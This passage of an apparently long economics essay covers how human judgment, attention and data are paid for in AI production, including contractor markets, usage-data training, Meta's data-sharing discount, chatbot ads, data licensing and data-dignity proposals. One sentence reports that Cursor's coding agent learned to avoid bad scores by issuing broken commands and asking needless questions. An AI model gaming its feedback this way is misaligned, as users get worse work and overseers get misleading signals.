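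The four companies' gross revenue is about 1 percent of the more than $600 billion in capital spending that the largest American technology companies planned for 2026, most of it on data centers. Data centers are also used to serve customers, so human judgment would be a larger share of the cost of training alone.

It is even smaller compared with the forecast in *No Last Mile*. Ansari estimates that the world spends $50 trillion a year on labor. A 5.9 percent share would be almost $3 trillion, more than 700 times what these companies pay their contractors. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model also includes work done within ordinary jobs, such as a clerk checking a chatbot's answers. Ansari thinks people now spend less than 1 percent of their time on such work. Even so, the industry would have to grow vastly larger before its size supported the forecast.

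Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for human judgment will last, because demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models improve. Foody is Mercor's chief executive, and his statement accompanied a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion. Investors evidently expect growth, but they don't need to believe that demand will be permanent, since a business that lasts ten years could justify that price.

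Rapid growth also fits the idea that experts are training their replacements, since a developer that wanted to automate legal work would first hire many lawyers. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether developers keep buying the same kind of judgment after their models have mastered the task. Ansari and colleagues propose a test along these lines that would track the hours people spend on each type of task before and after major model releases, but they have not yet reported any results.

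Mercor's forecasts suggest that its contractors will get a smaller share of its revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes financial documents that The Information obtained. About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecast 56 percent for 2030. Its direct costs are mainly payments to contractors, so a 56 percent margin would leave at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue for them, compared with at most 67 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

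Mercor is also buying more machine labor and tools that could replace human feedback. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports the company's statement that it spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on salaries. This probably refers to its own employees' salaries, so it doesn't show that Mercor spends more on machines than on contractors. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor acquired Deeptune in July 2026. Deeptune designs reinforcement learning environments, which developers can reuse.

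Even if the market for human judgment grows, it may need a narrower range of people. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) notes that as models approach perfect scores on existing tests, only the hardest questions still distinguish between them, and only elite experts can write those. The paper presents this as a reason why human judgment will stay scarce and valuable, but it is equally a reason to expect that most people will be unable to sell theirs.

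### A market test of human taste

The most direct recent evidence on whether people add something AI lacks concerns taste, the ability to tell what others will like. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games, with 1,025 participants in three studies. Each producer started from a plain version of a familiar game, such as falling blocks, directed an AI coding agent through three rounds of changes, and could play the game between rounds. For the competing games, a language model wrote one paragraph of instructions for the same agent, without access to the resulting game.

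Other participants, acting as buyers, then stated how much they would pay to play each new game for at least a minute instead of the plain version. The rules made it costly to misstate the amount, and producers earned whatever their buyer was willing to pay. Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games that AI had designed alone and 37 cents for those that people had directed. A second group of 180 producers, all creative professionals such as game developers and graphic designers, did better than the amateurs, but buyers still preferred the AI's games.

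The AI's games also got higher ratings for creativity. Its instructions were longer, at 235 words compared with 60 for amateurs and 89 for professionals, so it may simply have supplied more ideas. Producers who had watched the AI work made somewhat better games afterward, but these were still not as good as the AI's. People did not beat the AI among the best games either, though hundreds of different designers might have had an advantage there over one model that got the same request every time.

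Producers did not expect these results. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that their own game would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea.

People might still have a role in production if buyers cared who had made a product, but buyers in this market did not. The AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human-designed games when buyers knew nothing about their origin and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between those two figures was well within chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Buyers who were not told who had made the games could not distinguish the two kinds.

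Each game took minutes to make and cost less than a dollar, and Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure how far the results extend to music, books or scientific research, where a few exceptional people matter most. The professionals came from an online research platform and were probably not the best in their fields. But the design favored people in several ways. For example, only they could test and revise their games. Stronger models than those tested were available by the end of 2026, and better models seem more likely to widen the gap than to close it.

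The experiment provides less evidence about verification, because nobody had to find a hidden error or take responsibility for one. It does separate two roles that accounts of human taste often combine. People were worse than the AI at designing games for other people, but their willingness to pay still determined which games were better. In an ordinary market, a seller can learn which games are better from what customers buy and how long they play, without hiring anyone to judge.

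## Attention and usage data

Users' attention contributes to AI production in two ways. It produces usage data, which developers can use to train later models, and it brings in revenue that funds the systems, because companies can charge users for subscriptions or advertisers for a chance to reach them. A single conversation can provide both data and revenue.

### From a correction to a training example

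Raw usage data is mostly poor training material. A programmer's session is full of typing errors and abandoned ideas, and nobody marks which parts turned out to be right. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a method for extracting useful examples from the sessions of developers at Tencent Cloud who used a tool that suggests code as they type.

Suppose a programmer is writing a function to calculate delivery fees. The tool suggests charging $2 per kilogram, and she edits the code to add a $5 minimum.

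1. The system saves the code just before and just after her cursor at the moment of the suggestion. These two blocks mark a gap.
2. It follows the gap while she works. The gap closes when she moves to another file or alters either block.
3. It takes whatever code is in the gap at that point as the right answer, whether she typed it or accepted it from the tool.
4. She may have written ten more lines before moving on, so a larger language model trims the code to the one step that the tool should have suggested. Its instructions are to shorten and tidy the code without changing what it does.
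5. A model runs two further checks to remove bad examples.
6. Training then makes the tool more likely to produce the trimmed code when it meets the original surroundings.

The programmer never presses a rating button. After this training, users accepted 35.7 percent of suggestions, up from 25.7 percent. The improvement carried over to users outside the company and was still growing with the amount of data when the experiment ended.

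Dong and colleagues treat the final code as verified because a professional is responsible for the result. That seems too strong, since a programmer can leave a bug in the code and only find it a week later. But the AI developer still learns more from her correction than from a rating, because the correction shows what the answer should have been.

Chatbot users often correct the model by complaining. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a method that discards conversations without feedback and has a model turn the complaints in the rest into rules. If a user objects that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores the paper's effect on society, the rules are to write in plain language and to emphasize that effect. The model revises its report to follow those rules, and the original and revised versions become a preference pair, the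 same kind of training example that a paid rater would produce.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the complaint more directly. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet, wanting only a yes or a no, and complains when the model answers yes and then adds a sentence. For each word of the model's answer, the method divides the word's probability with the complaint in view by its probability without it, and uses the logarithm of that ratio as the training signal. If the complaint leaves the probability of "yes" unchanged but cuts the probability of continuing past it from 60 percent to 3 percent, the signal is 0 for "yes" and about −3 for the continuation, so training discourages only the part that annoyed the user.

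The coding company Cursor has built this kind of learning into its ordinary service. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Cursor's suggestion tool handled over 400 million requests a day and used each acceptance or rejection as a training signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar system for Cursor's coding agent. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company released a new version every five hours. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The agent also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, by issuing broken commands and by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits.

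Usage data can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that the people whose edits train a model may want different things from the people it later serves. A tool trained on bank programmers' edits might work poorly for game designers.

### The price Meta offers for usage data

Users rarely see a price for their data, since most trade it for a free or cheaper service without knowing how much their data lowers the price. Meta publishes one by offering software developers the same model at two prices. It does not train on their data in the standard tier, but it may in the contributor tier. The prices per million tokens come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, and the last two rows are calculated from them. Cached input is text that the system has recently processed and can reuse.

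| | Standard | Contributor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 | $0.10 | $1.15 |
| Cached input | $0.15 | $0.002 | $0.148 |
| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 | $4.05 |
| Average at 30 input tokens per output token | $1.35 | $0.10 | $1.24 |
| The same, with 90 percent of input cached | $0.39 | $0.02 | $0.37 |

The investor Tunguz uses the 30-to-1 ratio of input to output as typical of AI agents and concludes that Meta values its customers' data at $1.24 per million tokens. A company that used a billion tokens a day would save about $454,000 a year by sharing its data. This saving depends heavily on caching, which lowers the price of repeated input, and agents have a high ratio largely because they reread the same material at every step. With 90 percent of input cached, the company would save about $135,000 a year.

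Even the smaller figure doesn't measure only what Meta pays for human data, because the discount also attracts customers. Meta's *Models* describes the contributor tier as a way to lower the barrier to entry for people who want to experiment. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, compared the contributor prices with those of rivals' cheap models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. With 30 input tokens for each output token and no caching, Luna would cost about 23 cents per million tokens. A customer who would otherwise have chosen Luna therefore saves 13 cents per million tokens by giving Meta their data, about a tenth of $1.24.

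The gap also reflects how much customers will pay for secrecy. A law firm may choose the standard tier because its contracts forbid sharing, and Meta can charge it more for that reason even if the firm's data would be of little use. The two tiers also differ in their rate limits, which LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists as 100 requests a minute for contributors and 3,000 for standard customers.

Another problem is that people write only some of what Meta receives. An agent's traffic also includes program files, search results and the agent's own earlier output. If people typed 1 percent of the tokens and only those tokens had value, $1.24 per million tokens would amount to $124 per million human-typed tokens, or about 40 cents an hour for someone typing 40 words a minute. If people typed 10 percent, it would be about 4 cents an hour. But Meta may also want the machine-written part, since a record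 of an agent's attempts and their results can train another agent.

The discount goes to whoever pays the bill, often a company whose employees or customers wrote the prompts. They may get nothing.

The offer shows that a large developer will give up a good deal of revenue per token for usage data and the customers who come with it. It also looks like more than a short promotion, because Meta introduced these prices by early August 2026 and LLM Reference's *Meta Model API* (2026) still listed the contributor output price at $0.20 in November.

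### Advertising in AI assistants

Advertisers paid for people's attention long before AI developers trained on it, and in 2026 they began buying it inside chatbots on a large scale. OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February, and by August 31 the business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. In early December OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the annual rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the large online sale on November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

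Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, so advertising makes up about 4 to 6 percent. With more than a billion weekly users, that is at most $2 or $3 per user a year. One $20 monthly subscription brings in as much as advertising to 80 to 120 average users. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that ad agencies were complaining in August that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads.

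A conversation provides more information for targeting ads than a search query does. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what the user wants over several messages, then runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. Google has tested ads in AI Mode, its conversational search feature. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google is now hiring an engineering director to build ads for the Gemini app, and that these ads would also draw on several messages. The app has more than a billion monthly users. A company that sells users' attention also has a reason to hold it for longer than is good for them.

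The advertising group WPP Media expects ads in AI search to bring in $9.8 billion in 2026, $22.9 billion in 2027 and more than $120 billion by 2030 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year*). The 2026 figure is less than 1 percent of all advertising revenue. Much of the growth may come from spending that shifts from ordinary search ads, so it would not necessarily mean people's attention had become more valuable.

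### A fixed number of waking hours

Machine output can grow with the supply of computers, but a person has about 16 waking hours a day. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's business customers alone were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its models in October 2026, up 40 percent in three months. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would occupy about 150 million people for all their waking hours. If the traffic kept growing at the same rate, in about three years reading it would occupy everyone on Earth.

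People don't need to read most AI output, since agents pass a great deal of text to other programs. Attention becomes scarce only where a person has to take part, as when a film needs an audience, a seller needs a buyer or an employee has to check an agent's work. More machine output cannot replace the person in these cases. The elasticity of substitution between machine output and human attention is therefore low, so spending should shift toward attention as everything else gets cheaper.

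Advertising spending fits this pattern so far. Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026), a press release from the research firm WARC, forecasts growth of 11.9 percent in 2026, far faster than the world's total waking hours can grow. WARC attributes part of the increase to AI companies competing for customers and to AI tools that make ads more effective. It also cites the Olympics, the World Cup and the US midterm elections, so this one year's growth is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

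Scarcity would help people who earned little from work only if they received the money, and now they mostly receive free services instead. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta take almost 60 percent of advertising spending outside China. WARC forecasts that American advertisers will spend $1,395 per person in 2026. If they paid that money directly to the public, each person would receive about 24 cents per waking hour, which would be a welcome supplement to a wage but could not replace one. Much of the money would also come from the recipients' own purchases, because companies have to recover the cost of advertising from what they sell.

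### Attention without money

An advertiser will not pay more for a person's attention than it expects to gain from it. If one viewer in 500 buys a pair of shoes and the advertiser makes $30 on each pair, showing the ad to one person is worth at most 6 cents. If the viewers lose half their income and buy half as many shoes, showing the ad is worth at most 3 cents. If they can no longer afford shoes, it is worth nothing, even though they have as many waking hours as before.

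Differences between countries suggest how strong this effect is. WARC forecasts advertising spending of $170 per person in China and $13 in India. Advertisers spend about 107 times as much per American as per Indian, but average income differs by a factor of only roughly 30, so income cannot be the whole explanation. Indians also make more of their purchases in small shops and markets that hardly advertise. Still, the limited number of hours in a day has evidently not made attention expensive in places where people have little to spend.

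Total spending on advertising could keep rising even as most people's attention lost value. WARC's head of media data, Suzy Young, says that advertising is growing while many consumers struggle with the cost of living, because the gains from the AI boom go to some companies and consumers more than others. Sellers can concentrate on the people who still have money. If people earned little from work, their attention would therefore be worth something to advertisers only if they had another source of income, such as investments or state payments, and selling attention could not be that source for everyone.

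Advertising might still pay for poor people's access to AI. Suppose it costs $2 a year to serve a light user, and advertisers pay $3 for her attention. If her income falls and advertisers pay only $1, the company has a reason to limit or withdraw the free service. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper, serving her costs 20 cents. The service is profitable again, and she could have a capable assistant even if she can't pay her rent.

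Political campaigns are a partial exception because they want votes, and a person with no income has the same vote as a rich person. Campaigns will therefore have some demand for the attention of people without money as long as election results matter. This demand does not give companies that sell shoes or cars a reason to advertise to these people, or give developers a commercial reason to learn what they want from a product.

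### When agents browse and buy

AI agents also let people spend money without giving their attention to the shopping. *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google stopped charging for an agent that can shop and telephone businesses. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people* (Rijo, 2026) describes a version that operates delivery and taxi apps on a virtual phone, where the user only confirms the order. *AI Agents Forecast To Drive $100B In Sales By Next Year* (MediaPost, 2026) reports a forecast that agents will drive $100 billion in sales in 2027. That is a small part of world consumer spending, but the practice is new.

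Someone who once spent 40 minutes comparing vacuum cleaners may now spend 20 seconds approving one chosen by an AI agent. She sees fewer ads, and sellers have more reason to influence the agent, either by cutting their prices or by paying its owner to recommend them. WARC expects advertising spending to shift to AI assistants as more purchases begin there. Whoever controls the agent doesn't need to hold her attention for long to charge sellers for the chance to sell to her.

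In a world with little paid work, this would weaken the position even of people who had another income. Firms would still want them as customers, but their time would be worth less to advertisers, and a company that bought supplies through its own agents might not need anyone's attention.

Delegation also changes usage data. When a customer has an agent choose a vacuum cleaner for her, the agent's owner sees whether she approved the choice and whether she returned the machine, but no longer sees which models she looked at or which reviews she read twice. Approvals and returns provide fewer signals than browsing, but each is probably better evidence of what she wanted than a click.

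Corrections made at work are more vulnerable to automation. The method Dong and colleagues describe depends on professionals who fix an AI's mistakes because they are responsible for the result. If AI systems took over most paid work, fewer people would have that responsibility, and developers would have to hire experts to make the corrections or rely on automatic checks.

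## Why one person's data sells for little

Developers could not have built today's models without the writing of many millions of people. Most of those people received nothing for it, partly because developers copied it without permission. But even if developers had bought every page they used, most individuals would probably have earned very little, because a valuable collection can be made of parts that would each sell for little.

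### What the text would cost and what developers pay

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to hire people to write training text from scratch. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that writers type 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A 70,000-word novel would then cost $150. Even so, the text behind each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost more than training the model, usually 10 to 1,000 times more. For many recent models, the text would have cost more than $10 billion. Three of the ten large developers they examined would have owed more than a year's revenue.

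Writing costs far more than Kandpal and Raffel's method estimates. The fifteenth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million to produce before printing, but their method puts the cost at $85,560.

Their estimate measures the labor of writing the text, which can differ greatly from the text's value to a buyer. A developer would train on less text, repeat the text it had or generate more with a model rather than pay $10 billion for hastily typed words. Kandpal and Raffel also discuss the objection that people learn from free material all the time. For example, a programmer who gets promoted for using a trick from a blog does not owe the blogger a share of the raise.

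Actual payments are much smaller. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collects 73 publicly reported data deals. The 15 with published totals add up to $677.3 million. Only six of the 73 share revenue with the people who created the data, and the only published amount among those six is $2,500 per book, from the publisher HarperCollins. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the full price as $5,000 a title, which author and publisher split equally.

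The $677.3 million total is rough. It includes one year's value for some contracts and the full value of others, and News Corp's five-year, $250 million deal with OpenAI makes up 37 percent of it. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits rather than deals. Jia and colleagues caution that many contracts are secret and that their list leans toward large, American and English-language ones. A deal without revenue sharing can also help creators indirectly, for example by funding journalists' salaries. The list is therefore better evidence that direct payments to creators are rare than of what creators earn overall.

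Reddit, whose volunteers write nearly all of its content, had licensed its data for $203 million by early 2024 and paid those volunteers nothing. Even if Reddit had split the $60 million a year that Google pays it equally among the roughly 73 million people who used the site daily at the end of 2023, each user would have received only about 80 cents a year.

### The same data can go to many buyers

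The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued in 2020 that society gains most when many firms use the same data, because one firm's use does not leave less for the others. A firm that owns data may still prefer to keep them from competitors.

One person's data can sell for little because it is nonrival, meaning that several companies can use the same record at once. *Competing Data Intermediaries* models companies that buy data from people and resell it to another firm. A person can give the same data to several of these companies and collect a payment from each. But if two companies hold the same record, each can undercut the other until the resale price is close to zero. A company that expects this will offer the person little.

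Writers have even less bargaining power over published work, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on. A writer can sell a developer permission to use the text or a cleaner file of it, but she usually cannot stop the developer from getting the text elsewhere.

### When other people's data reveal yours

Prices also fall when people's data overlap, even with only two people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies platforms that buy personal data to predict what people are like.

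Suppose a platform earns $100 from each person whose tastes it can predict perfectly. Ana would want $50 to give up her privacy completely, and Ben would want $80. Their tastes have a correlation of 0.99, so either one's data reveal 98 percent of what there is to know about the other's tastes.

1. If only Ana's data were for sale, she would hold out for $50. Ben, in the same position, would hold out for $80.
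2. Now suppose Ana expects Ben to sell. The platform will know 98 percent about her whatever she does, so refusing protects only the last 2 percent of her privacy. That is worth $1 to her, and she accepts $1.
3. Ben expects Ana to sell, and for the same reason he accepts about $1.60.
4. The platform pays $2.60 for data that earn it $200.

These prices depend on Ana and Ben each expecting the other to sell. If both refused, they would keep all their privacy, and an offer of $1 would not persuade either of them to sell. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are possible, the platform gets the one that is best for it. Without that assumption, the platform could still buy Ben's data for almost as little. If it paid Ana her full $50, she would sell whatever Ben did, and Ben would still have to settle for $1.60.

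The sale can even do more harm than good. If Ben valued his privacy at $300, he would still accept about $6 once he expected Ana to sell. Together they would give up privacy worth $350 to them for $7 in payments, and the platform would earn $200.

Overlap matters less when data are imprecise. In another version of the model, each person's record contains as much random noise as information. Two people with identical tastes then still get a third of what each could have charged alone, because the second record helps the platform average out the noise in the first. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

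People who write for the public usually care more about effort and lost sales than about privacy, so the privacy model does not describe them exactly. But overlap with other people's writing also reduces what a developer will pay for theirs. A developer that already has 500 explanations of photosynthesis gains little from another. Even original text adds little to a large collection. By the Chinchilla formula, adding a million new tokens to 10 trillion lowers a language model's loss by about one billionth.

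### Dividing the value among contributors

Since each contribution is worth more or less depending on what else the developer has, it is hard to say what any one person's share should be. The best-known answer is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the branch of mathematics that studies bargaining and cooperation. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time and credits each with the value their data add on arrival. A contributor's share is the average over every possible order of arrival:

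φᵢ = average of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is contributor i's share, S is the group that arrived before i, and v is the value of a model trained on a group's data.

Suppose hospitals A and B have nearly identical archives of X-rays, and hospital C has an archive of blood tests. A model trained on any one archive is worth $60,000. Adding either X-ray archive to the other raises the model's value by only $6,000. Adding C's archive always raises it by $60,000, so a model trained on all three is worth $126,000.

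A adds $60,000 in the half of the possible orders where it arrives before B, and $6,000 in the half where it arrives after B. Its Shapley value is the average, $33,000, and B's is the same. C adds $60,000 in every order, so its Shapley value is $60,000.

| Hospital | Shapley value | Most it could charge on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A | $33,000 | $6,000 |
| B | $33,000 | $6,000 |
| C | $60,000 | $60,000 |
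| Total | $126,000 | $72,000 |

The last column shows why an ordinary market would not pay these shares. A developer that can buy from B and C loses only $6,000 by doing without A, so A cannot charge more than that. The same is true of B. The developer keeps the other $54,000 of value, although it would have paid A and B up to $66,000 if they had insisted on selling together.

Calculating exact Shapley values for a large dataset is impossible in practice because it requires the value of a model trained on every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form 7 groups, but 30 form about a billion. Researchers can estimate the values with mathematical shortcuts or by sampling random orders in which contributors' data could be added, but Kandpal and Raffel consider many of these methods impractical for large language models. They think methods that need less computation, which compare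 the wording of a model's output with its training text, are probably too inaccurate to decide who gets paid.

In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) assume that the value of a collection depends on the mix of data in it. They prove that as the number of owners I grows, one owner's share of that value falls roughly in proportion to log(I)/I, so going from 1,000 owners to 1 million makes the share about 500 times smaller. The share also depends on how much data the owner has and how far those data differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the trained model, so an owner whose data closely match the average gets even less.

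An estimate of someone's share of a model's value is useful only if its error is much smaller than the share itself. If one person contributed a hundred-thousandth of the value, ordinary differences between two training runs on the same data would probably hide that contribution. A developer could estimate the share of a large publisher or a whole website much more reliably than that of a single writer.

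### Buyers who know more than sellers

Sellers also face few large buyers. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the 73 entries that Jia and colleagues list. A large developer can also train small models on a sample of a dataset to measure how much the data improve them, while the owner may have only a vague idea of what the data are worth.

*Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models a developer that knows the quality of every dataset and sellers who can only guess it. If there is one seller and the developer makes a single final offer, the developer offers just enough to cover the cost of preparing and transferring the data. It could afford to pay more for good data, but the seller would infer from a higher offer that the data were good. The developer therefore offers the same low price whatever the quality, and the seller accepts.

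Letting sellers set prices does not necessarily help them. Suppose good data are worth $1 million to the developer and ordinary data $200,000, half of all datasets are good, and sellers correctly guess which kind they have 70 percent of the time. If sellers ask for what they expect their data to be worth, those who guess "good" ask for $760,000 and those who guess "ordinary" ask for $440,000. The developer rejects ordinary data at either price. It gains $240,000 when it buys good data at the higher price and $560,000 when it buys good data at the lower one. On average, about three of every 20 sellers have good data and ask for the lower price.

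This probably exaggerates the developer's advantage. A shrewd seller would notice that the developer pays $440,000 only when the data are worth $1 million, and would ask for more. He and colleagues report that the developer still profits from its knowledge under a different bargaining procedure, but that this profit disappears as sellers become able to judge quality as accurately as the developer.

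Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe almost the reverse problem. A buyer must examine data to judge them, and can then copy them. Sellers may therefore refuse to show much, and a buyer who cannot tell good data from bad will not pay a high price for either. Each account can be true of different sales, depending on how much a small sample reveals. In both cases, the owner of unusually good data may struggle to get a price that reflects their quality.

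Good data can still earn a great deal when it is used to train the most capable models. He and colleagues assume that a model which solves a fraction z of all tasks needs (1/(1 − z))^(1/b) − 1 units of computing, where b is the quality of its data. Raising b from 0.5 to 1 saves 2 units for a model that solves half of all tasks, but 9,900 units for one that solves 99 percent. These figures come from an assumed formula rather than measurements, but they suggest why a developer might pay almost nothing for ordinary web pages and a high price for a specialist's work.

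### When developers can copy without paying

A developer has much less reason to bargain if it can legally take the data. In the United States, this depends on *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two 2025 rulings by federal judges in California. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that this did not excuse downloading books from pirate websites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge accepted Meta's fair use defense even though its books came from pirate websites, but stressed that the writers who sued might have won with better evidence.

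The first appeals court decision in an AI copyright case came on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The Third Circuit rejected its fair use defense. The ruling has limited implications for chatbots because the ROSS tool did not generate text and competed more directly with Westlaw than a chatbot does with most books, as Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. The court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

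Lawyers disagree about how far the court's reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* will reach. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), which warns of trouble for AI developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule that keeps people from owning an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

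The legality of training a generative model on copyrighted work is still unsettled in the United States, and the uncertainty affects prices. A developer that expects to win in court will pay for a license only if it costs less than the remaining legal risk or provides something extra, such as clean files or prompt access to new articles.

### What the Anthropic settlement priced

After the *Bartz* ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Its terms do not support treating $3,000 as the going rate for training on a book.

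Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement by one of the authors' law firms, says the settlement money covers books Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries. The agreement settles only claims over past conduct and gives Anthropic no license for future training. Anthropic had to destroy the downloaded files, and it certified that it had not used them in any commercial model.

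The amount makes more sense as the price of avoiding a trial. Without proof of lost sales, US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 500,000 books, the total could have been from $375 million to $75 billion. Under the same judge's ruling, Anthropic could have trained on these books lawfully by buying them. At $20 a copy, they would have cost $10 million, less than 1 percent of the settlement, plus the expense of scanning.

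The $5,000 a title in HarperCollins's deal is better evidence of what permission to train on a book can earn. But that is only one deal, and a developer that wanted 500,000 books would probably pay less for each.

### Why stronger rights might not be enough

Requiring permission for all training would end free copying but leave the other causes of low prices in place. Dai and colleagues model a market in which creators have full property rights and one AI firm sets the prices. They find that creators still put too little effort into their work.

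Suppose each hour that an original writer spends on an article adds $100 to the firm's revenue. The work gets harder as she goes on, so she would need at least $50 to work the fifth hour and $100 to work the tenth. Ideally she would work ten hours. But the firm pays the same rate for every hour, so to get the tenth it would have to pay $100 for each of the ten, which would leave it no profit. It makes the most profit by paying $50 an hour, for which she works five hours.

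The shortfall in effort is smaller for writers who follow a common trend. Their work repeats the same errors and conventions, so each extra hour from them adds less than the one before. If they all work less, the remaining hours become more valuable, which gives the firm a reason not to cut their pay too far. In a very large market, these writers' effort falls to 79 percent of the ideal, compared with 50 percent for the original writer. Dai and colleagues call this difference the *originality penalty*. Both percentages are relative to each writer's own ideal, so an original writer can still earn more than an imitator.

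Free copying does worse in the model because the firm pays nothing, so creators do no work. The model overstates this effect, since people also write for readers, employers, reputation or pleasure. But the evidence Dai and colleagues cite suggests that free copying can still weaken the motives that produced the data. Traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared, and a field experiment found that Google's AI summaries drew readers away from the publishers whose pages they summarized.

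Dai and colleagues also argue that, over time, writers rely on models more as the models improve, and their work becomes more alike, which leaves the next model with less to learn. Unlike ordinary model collapse, this can happen even if the developer keeps buying new work from people. The result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in practice would depend on how much writers let AI shape their work. If the effect is large, the low prices developers now pay for original work would eventually hurt them, but no single writer could use that to bargain for more.

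## Proposals to pay people for their data

Because one person's data sells for so little, most proposals for paying people have them bargain as a group. These proposals are based on the view that companies should pay people for the data they create and give them a say in its use. This view is called *data dignity*, though some supporters call it data as labor.

### From tiny payments to mediators

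The computer scientist Jaron Lanier set out an early proposal to pay people for their data in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* One of his examples is automatic translation, which relies on a vast number of translations made by people. Those translators earn nothing from the software, even when they lose customers to it. Lanier wanted computer networks to record where each piece of data came from, so that translators would receive a tiny payment whenever a program used their work.

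*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that users help to make the data that companies usually treat as capital they create themselves by observing people. Ignoring this contribution, the paper argues, gives users little reason to supply good data. It expects the dominant buyers to resist treating data as labor because they have profited from free data. Users would therefore need a counterweight, such as competition, regulation or a data labor movement.

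In the *Harvard Business Review* the same year, Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, two of that paper's authors, described a bargaining body they called a *mediator of individual data*. It would negotiate royalties or wages for its members, much as a union does, and pass the money on to them.

A mediator acting for both Ana and Ben could get them more than the $2.60 they received by selling separately. It could refuse any offer below $130, the value they put on their privacy, and the platform would still gain at any price under $200, the amount it earned from their data. If Ben valued his privacy at $300, the mediator would turn down the sale because no price could benefit both the sellers and the platform.

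### From a contribution to a payment

A working scheme needs four things.

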